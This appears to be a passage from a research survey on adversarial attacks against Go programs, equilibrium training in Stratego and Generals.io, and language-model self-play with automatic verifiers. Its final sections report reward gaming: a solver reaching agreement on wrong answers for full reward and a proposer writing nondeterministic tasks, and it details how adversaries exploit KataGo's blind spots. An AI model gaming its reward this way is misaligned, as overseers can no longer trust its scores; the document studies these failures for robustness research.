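In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, which added attack positions to its self-play. The second put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, trained from scratch. They then trained new adversaries against each program. The table shows how often the adversaries won.

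| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
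| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from outside the loop | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from outside the loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Original adversary, not retrained | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries except the gift attack captured circular groups. For scale, Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

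### Adding attack positions to KataGo's training

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions based on the adversary's strategy. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that some of these came from the adversary's games and others from online players who had found more circular positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent, which is still small. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers were contributing about 133,000 games a week in mid-2026, so 0.08 per cent would be about 106 games a week.

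After this small amount of adversarial training, the defended network no longer lost any games to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained a ring-attacking adversary further against the December 2023 network, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence, its win rate rose as high as 92 per cent. The new attack built a slightly different shape inside the ring, with two places where opposing stones cut each other apart.

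KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary and from the gift attack in February 2024. Further training then produced an adversary that made a larger, longer ring and beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo in 72 per cent of games at 10 million visits. The defence therefore made attacks harder but didn't come close to stopping them.

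*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine learned these attacks by hand. The first retrained ring attack failed more than 20 times before Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits, because KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. Pelrine eventually succeeded with a move that threatened to capture a tail of stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail, which would still have left it ahead, and then played elsewhere instead of saving the ring.

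The attack with the bigger ring was easier. Pelrine failed only twice before using it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits. Training on earlier rings had evidently not taught the network to handle a larger one, though a person would see nothing new in it.

Wu's explanation is that there are too many kinds of circular group. The outcome can depend on the size of the ring, its eyes, the state of the stones inside, and the liberties of every group involved. Suppose we distinguish only three sizes of ring, three kinds of eye and three states for the inner stones, and allow ten liberty counts for each of three groups. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 27,000 cases, before adding complications such as shared liberties. Ordinary capturing races have just as many variations, but self-play produces them all the time.

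Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because there will always be some combination that the added examples don't cover, and an adversary needs to find only one.

### The gift attack and the superko rule

The gift attack depends on superko, a rule that stops games from repeating forever, and not on circular groups. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones. Situational superko is looser and forbids such a move only if the same player would also be next to play.

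The adversary sets up a place where KataGo already has one stone, next to an adversary group that should be dead.

1. KataGo adds a second stone beside the first, for no good reason, and leaves the pair with one liberty.
2. The adversary plays on that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to capture the adversary's new stone by playing where its own first stone had been. This would restore the board to its state before step 1, so positional superko forbids it.
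4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye, and the dead group comes to life.

Under situational superko, KataGo could recapture in step 3, because it was KataGo's turn before step 1 and would be the adversary's turn once the position was restored. KataGo would still have gained nothing from the first gift.

By move 24 of one sample game, KataGo put its chance of winning at 98 per cent. The gifts it began offering at move 206 were harmless at first, but one at move 344 revived a large group, and KataGo repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366. The adversary won by 10.5 points, far less than the typical margin after KataGo loses a circular group.

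KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives a marker on any move that superko currently forbids. But the marker can appear only after the adversary has captured the two stones, which is too late. Wu found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. Wu estimates that the version of superko affects the right move in fewer than one position in a thousand. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games where giving up two stones does no harm, and Wu's best guess is that the network generalised from these cases.

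Search helps much more here than with rings, because the punishment comes within two or three moves. The trained adversary lost its advantage when KataGo searched more deeply. Pelrine could make the trick work only when KataGo played with a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift. Even so, the adversary won nine games in ten at a superhuman setting, and training it took 6 per cent as much compute as training its victim.

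Any explanation that applies only to rings is therefore incomplete. A network doesn't need to combine information from across the board to evaluate a three-move exchange in one corner. In both the gift and the ring, a common pattern in the training games has an exception that hardly ever appeared in them.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each new attack reveals another gap, repeating the process might eventually close them all. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a loop that used far more adversarial games than KataGo's developers had:

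1. Train the victim further, with 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary further against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen level of search or runs out of its compute budget.
3. Start again with the improved adversary, for nine rounds in all.

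Each victim soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. With enough search, it also beat all the earlier adversaries. The adversaries also beat earlier victims, so neither side was cycling through strategies and forgetting what it had learned. By the standards of the league training described earlier, this was steady progress.

But the last adversary still won 42 per cent of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits, and up to 90 per cent at lower visit counts. It used 26 per cent as much training compute as the victim. It also attacked a ring, this time with only a minimal group inside. Tseng and colleagues judged that the differences between all these rings were subtle for humans, and no version was much harder for a person to defend against than another.

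The victims from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds seemed more robust because the adversaries trained against them did relatively badly. The last adversary then beat all three, even when they used a lot of search, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training. Anyone who stopped the loop after round eight might have concluded that the defence had worked.

A second test used an adversary that had learned to beat an undefended KataGo network without search but had played no part in the nine rounds. It learned its own ring attack, which left many of its stones one move from capture. After 500 GPU-days of training, it won more than 60 per cent of games against the final victim at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. It reached an 81 per cent win rate at 512 visits with less than 5 per cent of the victim's compute.

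The new adversary did much worse against deeper search, winning only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits after 1,401 GPU-days, when its progress had stalled. The original adversary had quickly gone from beating the undefended KataGo at low search to beating it at high search. So the nine rounds did provide some protection, mainly by increasing the compute needed to attack a victim that searches deeply.

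The final victim also kept losing a few per cent of its games against adversaries it had already faced, and more when it searched very little. It had apparently learned to handle most examples of each attack without learning a simple general rule.

### Transformers and mixed networks

Most Go programs have used convolutional networks, in which each layer moves information roughly one point, so crossing a 19×19 board takes about 18 layers. With two convolutional layers per block, as in AlphaZero, a six-block network moves information only about 12 points. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a network with only six blocks can't take in the whole board, and may therefore be unusually weak with very large groups and capturing races.

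KataGo's main networks are deeper and don't rely on convolution alone. One of Wu's early improvements let the network combine information from the whole board within a single layer. This made it much stronger, but didn't stop it from misjudging circular groups. A rough summary of the rest of the board doesn't show which stones connect to which.

A vision transformer, a transformer adapted to images, is a better test because it connects distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play, using 563 GPU-days. They estimated that at 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best professionals. It won two of three games against professionals, but with 65,536 visits per move.

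According to the project page *Vision transformer*, the transformer's one loss was to the professional Ryan Li, who played the Flying Dagger, the opening that Shin later used against KataGo. KataGo had trained on hand-made positions from this opening, but the transformer had not. The transformer won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid the opening. It had a different architecture but learned from the same kind of games, and it had the same gap.

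The same thing happened with rings. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games at 512 visits, far more than its ordinary playing strength could explain. After further training it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where distance is much less of an obstacle.

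A mixture of the two designs has done better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The paper compares two ten-block networks for 19×19 Go, one entirely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks spread among seven convolutional ones.

Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a circular group. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70.4 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the mixed one. The mixed network also better predicted which side would own the circular group at the end of the game. Its mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network, on a scale where a certain but wrong prediction scores 4. Always giving both sides even odds would score 1,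 so the mixed network still made serious mistakes.

The same two networks differed on ladders, which are long zigzag chases across the board. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small addition to predict, from the network's internal numbers, whether the chased stones would escape. The addition was right 59 per cent of the time with the convolutional network and 80 per cent with the mixed one. About a million human games supplied more than 1.6 million examples of ladders, so rarity can't explain the convolutional network's poor handling of them. Architecture does seem to matter for patterns that stretch across the board.

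But ResTNet faced a much easier test than the programs in the table above. Ju and colleagues used the old adversary rather than training a new one against their network. KataGo's defence had also cut the old adversary's wins to zero, and that result was little guide to how it would do against the next adversary. The 720 games came from only 24 starting positions, so the result may depend on the particular rings in them. And the networks had learned from a million games between strong human players rather than from self-play, so the experiment doesn't show what a mixed network would learn by playing itself.

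KataGo released transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei, an online service for analysing Go games, says they give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but doesn't mention circular groups. No one appears to have published a test of these networks on circular groups or trained an adversary against them, so it isn't known whether they are safer than KataGo's older networks.

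There is reason to expect some improvement from the new networks, because they are stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built. If they learned from KataGo's usual data, they have also seen its added ring positions. A first check would take little effort, because the existing adversaries could play against them without any changes. A good result would still need confirming by training an adversary against the new networks, since every earlier defence looked effective until somebody did that.

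### Weighing the four explanations

The transformer experiment rules out convolution as the sole cause. Architecture could still matter by affecting how many examples a network needs before it learns to follow a group all the way round. The difference between Ju and colleagues' two networks, which learned from the same human games, is evidence for this effect. Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

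The rarity explanation has more support. It fits Wu's account, the gift attack and the Flying Dagger, and adding examples reliably stopped whichever attack they came from. But if rarity were the whole problem, the nine rounds of training should have cured it. In every round, 18 per cent of the victim's games were against an opponent that was trying to capture a ring, and the victim still lost to slightly different rings. The network also generalises poorly from the examples it gets, whereas humans usually need only a few.

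After ruling out convolution, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against an opponent with its own strength and habits may explore too little to reach positions where its way of judging groups fails. However, Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from games among many different humans and still lost to the ring attack 70 per cent of the time. A variety of opponents is evidently not enough if none of them plays for rings. Strong humans have little reason to try, because another strong human would count the liberties and escape.

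This suggests a narrower version of the self-play explanation. A copy of the program is a bad opponent for finding this fault because it misjudges the ring in the same way, so neither side rates an attack on it as worthwhile. An opponent needs some incentive to look for the mistake. The adversaries had one, which is why the victims learned things from their games that they had not learned from tens of millions of ordinary games.

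The remaining explanation, that deep learning in general causes the mistake, is hard to test because every superhuman Go program uses a deep network. Convolutional networks, a transformer and networks trained on human games have all made the same mistake, as this explanation predicts. But it doesn't account for why the mixed network lost only a third as often as the convolutional one, or show what to change. The current evidence best fits a combination of rarity and poor generalisation, with architecture affecting the severity of the problem.

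### Proposed cures

Finding new attacks takes much more compute than defending against known ones. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims to resist them. (The final adversary's figure of 26 per cent is much lower because the victim's total includes KataGo's original self-play.) Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to produce a wide variety of attacks with less compute. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside a network directly instead of searching for a real position that would have the same effect. If attacks took little enough compute to produce, a program might train on so many that few gaps remained.

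The paper's second suggestion is to make the victim learn more from each attack. If a network could learn from one endangered ring how to recognize the same danger in others, it would not need thousands of examples. Existing training methods don't achieve this, and the paper doesn't propose a specific one that would. ResTNet may be a partial answer, but only an adversary trained against it could show whether it has learned about rings in general or just does better on those 24.

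They also propose replacing ordinary self-play with training on a population of players, as in PSRO, or with DeepNash's method of approaching an equilibrium. Such training might discover the ring attack by itself and teach the program to resist it. But the attack is hard to find, and the original adversary needed more than 2,000 GPU-days to do so. Keeping more old opponents wouldn't have helped the final victim of the nine rounds much, since it already beat all the old ones and needed opponents with new strategies.

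The last proposal is to let the victim keep learning while people attack it. All the adversaries in these experiments trained against a frozen network. If the program had updated itself after each loss, Pelrine would have found it harder to repeat the same trick over 20 attempts. But anyone can download KataGo, train an adversary against a private copy, and save the attack for a game that matters, so the program could learn from that game only after losing it.

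## Whether large games of hidden information need equilibrium methods: Stratego and Generals.io

Tseng and colleagues suggested that Go programs might borrow training methods from games of hidden information, but researchers disagree about whether even those games need such methods. Some argue that hidden information causes ordinary self-play to cycle, so a program needs an algorithm with a convergence guarantee, such as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), fictitious play or PSRO. Others argue that policy-gradient self-play does just as well if a penalty keeps the policy from changing too fast or becoming too predictable. Programs trained with such penalties have now beaten the best humans at Stratego and Generals.io, which are both far too large to solve.

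A policy-gradient method plays games with its current policy and compares the result after each move with its value estimate. It raises the probability of moves that did better than estimated and lowers that of moves that did worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual version, limits how far one update can change a move's probability.

### How a penalty damps cycling

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria...*, studied an update rule called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, the new policy π is the one that maximises

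(average of q(a) under π) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_t).

Here q(a) is the average result of action a against the current opponent, π_t is the current policy, and ρ is a reference policy, for instance one that makes every action equally likely. KL(π, ρ) is the sum over actions of π(a) × log(π(a)/ρ(a)). It measures how far π is from ρ, and is zero when they match. The number α sets the strength of the pull toward the reference, and η sets the size of the step. If the reference treats all actions equally, the solution is

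π_{t+1}(a) proportional to [π_t(a) × e^(η × q(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

Suppose a player uses this rule against a copy of itself in rock-paper-scissors, with η = 2, starting from 50 per cent rock. The table gives the player's percentages of rock, paper and scissors and its exploitability, with and without the pull toward the reference.

| Updates | Policy, α = 0 | Exploitability | Policy, α = 0.5 | Exploitability |
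|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 47, 39, 14 | 0.33 | 41, 37, 22 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 7, 73, 20 | 0.66 | 28, 39, 33 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 2, 10, 88 | 0.78 | 32, 31, 37 | 0.06 |

Without the pull, the policy swings from rock to paper to scissors, and the swings get wider. With α = 0.5, the exponent in the formula is 1/2, so every update takes a square root. This brings the probabilities closer together, and the swings die out. A weaker pull needs smaller steps. With α = 0.1, swings near the equilibrium grow at η = 2 and die out only when η is below about 0.6.

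The pull also shifts the point where the policy settles. When scissors carries double stakes, α = 0.5 and small steps bring the policy to about 44 per cent rock, 33 per cent paper and 23 per cent scissors, instead of the equilibrium's 40, 40 and 20. That policy loses 0.12 per game to an opponent who always plays rock. A program can remove this bias by weakening the pull during training, or by moving the reference, as Savcı's method does.

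This approach now has convergence proofs too. Magnetic mirror descent converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the best policy found during training approaches a regularised equilibrium, though the final policy may not. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, added a global convergence result. Both sides therefore train toward something close to an equilibrium, and the dispute is only over whether this takes a population of opponents or a calculation of regrets.

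### Exact measurements in smaller games

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) tested the two approaches in games where exploitability could be computed exactly. The games were liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on 3×3 boards, in which players can't see each other's pieces. These games have between 6 and 27 million information sets, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. The team wrote software that finds an exact best response in under two minutes.

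The researchers compared three general policy-gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, with neural-network versions of fictitious play, PSRO and CFR, and with the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. In total, they did 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

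The policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal to one another. Fictitious play and DeepNash's method sometimes matched them. In the four board games, the median setting for PSRO had an exploitability of about 0.99 or 1, where 1 means losing every game to a best response.

Rudolph and colleagues also suggest why earlier researchers found PPO so weak in these games. When the reference policy gives every action equal probability, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable play. The best results came with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries default to between 0 and 0.01. Researchers who kept the defaults were therefore testing policy gradients with almost no protection against cycling.

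This is good evidence that PPO is a serious competitor, but weaker evidence that population methods are inferior. Rudolph and colleagues tested one method from each family, and four of the five games are very similar. PSRO trains a new agent from scratch in every round, so 10 million steps may be far too few for it. Samuel Sokota, who led the work on magnetic mirror descent, was also on the team. The team expected the rival methods to lose and asked readers to scrutinise how it had tuned them.

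None of the networks came close to the assurance that CFR can give. In a check of their code, magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate exploitability of 0.14 in one form of hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one form of hidden Hex. An exploitability of 0.20 means a best response would win about 60 per cent of games. Tabular CFR, which stores every information set separately, got below 0.0005 in the first game and to about 0.001 in the second. Such a table is impossible for Stratego, so all the methods compared there have an unknown exploitability.

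### DeepNash's record at Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board. When one piece attacks another, both players reveal the pieces' ranks and remove the weaker one, or both if they are equal. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. A player may face more than 10^33 possible arrangements of hidden pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Poker programs track every hand the opponent could hold, but Stratego has far too many arrangements for that method.

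*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that used no search. It trained with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, then made the resulting policy the new reference and repeated the process. The paper reports that this converged in practice to an approximate equilibrium, but nobody can compute a best response in Stratego to check.

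DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon, where *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third. But *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most strong players had left the site by then. The opponents also didn't know that they were facing a program or that its policy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, where people did know, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Its Gravon record is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in the worst case.

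### Ataraxos

The same paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, introduced Ataraxos, the first program to beat a top human at Stratego. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. They trained on 163 million games of self-play in a week on 16 H100 graphics processors. Training these two networks and the one described below, which predicts hidden pieces, cost less than $8,000 in total. DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

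For moves, the reference policy picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. The pull toward this policy starts at α = 0.05 and falls to about 0.002 by the end of training, while the updates also become smaller. The program stayed weak when the pull fell too slowly, but when it fell too fast, the policy improved quickly at first, then became predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

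A further network, the belief network, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. It works across the board one piece at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, and learned from self-play games in which the true pieces were available as answers. Ataraxos uses it to search before each move:

1. Draw a set of possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from the belief network. The number is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves.
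2. Try every legal move against every arrangement. Continue each line to a depth of 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides.
3. Average the value estimates at the end of the lines to get q(a) for each move.
4. Apply one update of the kind described above, with a weak pull toward the reference (0.002) and a stronger one toward the move network's own policy (0.02). Draw the move from the result.

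The formula gives each move a probability proportional to [e^q × ρ^0.002 × π^0.02]^(1/0.022), where π is the move network's policy. If two moves start out equal and the search gives one a value 0.02 higher, that move becomes about 2.5 times as likely as the other. A difference of 0.1 makes it more than 90 times as likely. Ataraxos still randomises between moves with similar values, which helps to hide its pieces.

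Search added about 120 Elo points, but when the team removed the pull toward the move network, the program played about 360 points worse than the network without search. The search had learned to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. Search can make a program worse in a game of hidden information because it depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays. The belief network also relies on the assumption that the opponent arranges and moves pieces as Ataraxos would. Its training included random disruptions meant to help with unfamiliar opponents, but someone who bluffs in a way that Ataraxos never does might still mislead it.

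Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran player calls the best ever. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The match was a better test than DeepNash's games on Gravon because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to study it between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then lost 38 of 40 games to Ataraxos.

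Results from Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, give some further evidence against easy exploits. Niemeijer won 21 of 50 games, with 3 draws, against a version without search. He then won 14 of another 50, with 5 draws, against a version that added search but arranged its pieces the same way. If he had found a reliable weakness in those arrangements, he should have done better the second time.

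All of this could easily miss an exploit that is hard to find. In Go, Kellin Pelrine already knew how the attack on the defended KataGo worked, but still failed more than 20 times before it succeeded. Niemeijer played 20 games of full Stratego and had no adversary to learn from.

### Generals.io without a population

In the online game Generals.io, two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base, called a general. Both move at the same time, every half second. They see only their own territory, the cells next to it, and a scoreboard of each side's total land and army.

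Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, recounts two attempts to build a program that plays Generals.io. The first began by imitating 16,320 human games. Plain self-play then produced an extremely aggressive player, which reached the top 100 on the public ladder but lost to people who knew how to defend. Straka added rewards for gaining land, army and castles, plus a pool of three opponents taken from training, and the resulting player reached the top 25.

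*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the second program, which Straka and Schmid also presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its network was trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, using no human games or intermediate rewards. It played only against its current self, with no pool of other opponents. Early games started with the generals close together so that random play would sometimes capture one. Training took seven days on four graphics processors, with a simulator thousands of times faster than the original.

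The program ranked first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the ladder, winning 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans, who play as Mithraaaa and shimatetsu, 189–67 and 32–18. Straka reports that it has since dropped to second, as other programmers build on the published code.

In matches, the program uses a running average of its network weights over roughly the last 1,000 training rounds. From round 4,000 onwards this average was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version, and it was still 32 points ahead near the end. Straka and colleagues suspect that the average retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer faces, which is also the purpose of training against a pool of old opponents. If so, the program gets some of that benefit without playing them. Averaging weights is different from averaging policies, though,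 so the guarantee for fictitious play doesn't apply.

The second program shows that a learner can overtake the best humans at such a game without a population. Whether a population would have left fewer weaknesses is unclear, because the network, the amount of training and the starting point all changed at once. Mithraaaa's 256 games make a simple, repeatable trick unlikely. The losses are hard to interpret, since even an equilibrium player sometimes loses when it has to guess what the opponent is doing.

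### A feasible test with a trained adversary

Computing exact exploitability is infeasible for both games. Even for hidden Hex, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a 3×3 board because it was the largest on which an exact calculation was feasible. For larger games, *NashPG* (2025), which proposes another regularised method, freezes the policy and trains a new PPO player from scratch to beat it. The same test would work for Stratego and Generals.io. Both teams have published their code, and anyone who needed a copy of Ataraxos could train one for the original $8,000.

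The adversary that beat KataGo used at most 14 per cent of its victim's training compute. The same share would be about 380 GPU-hours for Ataraxos, or less than $1,000, and 94 GPU-hours for the Generals.io program. An adversary's training should get harder gradually, as it did in the attack on KataGo. In Stratego, it should also start against Ataraxos's move network alone and face the searching version later, because the search takes about 1.26 seconds of processor time per move. That adds up to about 13 minutes in a self-play game of average length, so 10,000 games against the searching version would take nearly as much compute as Ataraxos's whole week of self-play.

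A first test that could need even fewer resources is to run Ataraxos's own search against its move network, without the pull toward that network. This version of the search plays badly in general because it is tuned to the network's quirks, but against the network its assumptions about hidden pieces and later moves would be nearly correct. It might therefore beat the network while losing to ordinary players, much as the KataGo adversary did. However, it could miss plans that need several unusual moves in a row, because it simulates normal play by both sides after the first move.

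Neither side has an inherent advantage in these games, so an equilibrium player would score at least 50 per cent against any adversary, counting draws as half. If an adversary scored 60 per cent, the agent it beat would have an exploitability of at least 0.20. If it failed to score above 50 per cent, the attack might just be weak. Researchers could check this by first attacking a version of Ataraxos whose penalty fell too quickly, since Sokota and colleagues found such versions easy to exploit.

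The same test could address the original disagreement. Researchers could train two Generals.io programs with the same network and compute, one by plain self-play and the other with a population, and then attack each with adversaries given equal compute.

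## Language models that set their own tasks: what an automatic check secures

In Stratego and Generals.io, players face an opponent, and the rules determine who wins. Writing a proof or a working program involves no opponent, so researchers adapt self-play to language models by having a proposer write tasks and a solver attempt them. An automatic verifier, such as a proof checker or a test suite, determines which answers earn reward. Often a single model plays both roles under different instructions. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random weights, the model has already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

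### The Absolute Zero loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python as the verifier. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples. For predicting outputs, the loop works as follows:

1. **Propose.** The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different.
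2. **Check the task.** Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of banned packages and returns the same output both times. That output becomes the correct answer.
3. **Solve.** The model sees the program and input, and predicts the output. It makes several attempts.
4. **Reward.** The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong one, or 1 if the format is wrong. The proposer earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, but nothing if they all succeeded or all failed.
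5. **Update.** Training makes responses more likely if they scored above the average for that role and kind of task.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts. The proposer earns 0.875 if one succeeds, 0.5 if four do and 0.125 if seven do. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for the hardest tasks that the solver still sometimes solves. Very hard tasks are a gamble, since eight failures earn nothing. If the solver's true success rate is p, the proposer's average reward is

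(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8.

This peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26 per cent. It is 0.50 for tasks the solver gets right half the time and 0.29 for those it gets right one time in twenty.

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on code and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written tasks. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task involved code. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points overall, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

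Most of the gain came from training the solver on checked tasks, not from training the proposer. The full method raised the general-purpose 7B model's average from 39.8 to 46.8. When the team trained only the solver and didn't reward the model for proposing good tasks, the average still reached 45.4, about four-fifths of the full gain.

### Majority votes and language games

Python can't directly mark a maths question written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced it with a vote. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers match the most common one, the proposer earns

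1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. Before the penalty, five matching answers out of ten earn 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn nothing. The solver then trains only on questions where between three and seven answers matched.

A vote among a solver's answers measures only whether they agree. If the solver makes the same mistake on six attempts and finds the right answer on three, the vote marks the mistake as correct, and training makes it more common. A Go program has a similar problem when it plays a copy of itself that misjudges circular groups in the same way. The 4-billion-parameter model in these experiments improved for three rounds and then got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round.

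*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used no proposer. Its model played itself at tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, all zero-sum and played in text. The rules decided each result exactly, and the team then tested the model on maths and general reasoning.

The table gives average benchmark scores before and after training. Each system used different benchmarks, so the scores can't be compared between systems.

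| System | What decides the reward | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| SPIRAL | Rules of the games | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL | Rules of the games | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |

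The Qwen models gained 7 to 10 points, while the Llama models and OctoThinker, which derives from Llama, gained 2 to 3. Much of the benefit seems to depend on what the model learned before self-play. Tic-tac-toe involves no algebra, so these games probably strengthen habits the model already had, such as working through cases one by one.

SPIRAL also has some familiar problems of self-play. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its benchmark gains levelled off. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit that opponent. In self-play, the model won 51 or 52 per cent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. A model that cycled through strategies without improving overall could produce the same figures, so the evidence of progress comes from the benchmarks. Nobody has reported training an adversary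 against the model to test how well it plays the games.

The first player usually has an advantage at tic-tac-toe, so a win from that position deserves less credit. SPIRAL keeps a running average of results for each game and player position, and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player averages +0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. In a version without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its general reasoning score fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

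### Keeping bad tasks out of training

A collapse can also begin with the tasks. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it had written. They separately varied the solver's reward and the filter on new tasks. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The model started at about 14 per cent accuracy.

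| Filter on new tasks | Solver's reward | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On | Matching Python's output | 71% |
| On | Agreement among its own answers | 67% |
| Off | Matching Python's output | Under 1% |
| Off | Agreement among its own answers | Under 1% |

Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output could change between runs, for instance because Python doesn't always list the members of a set in the same order. This made checking answers against Python uninformative. When the reward was based on agreement among the solver's own answers, the solver could earn full marks by settling on one answer, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its answers almost always agreed and were almost never correct.

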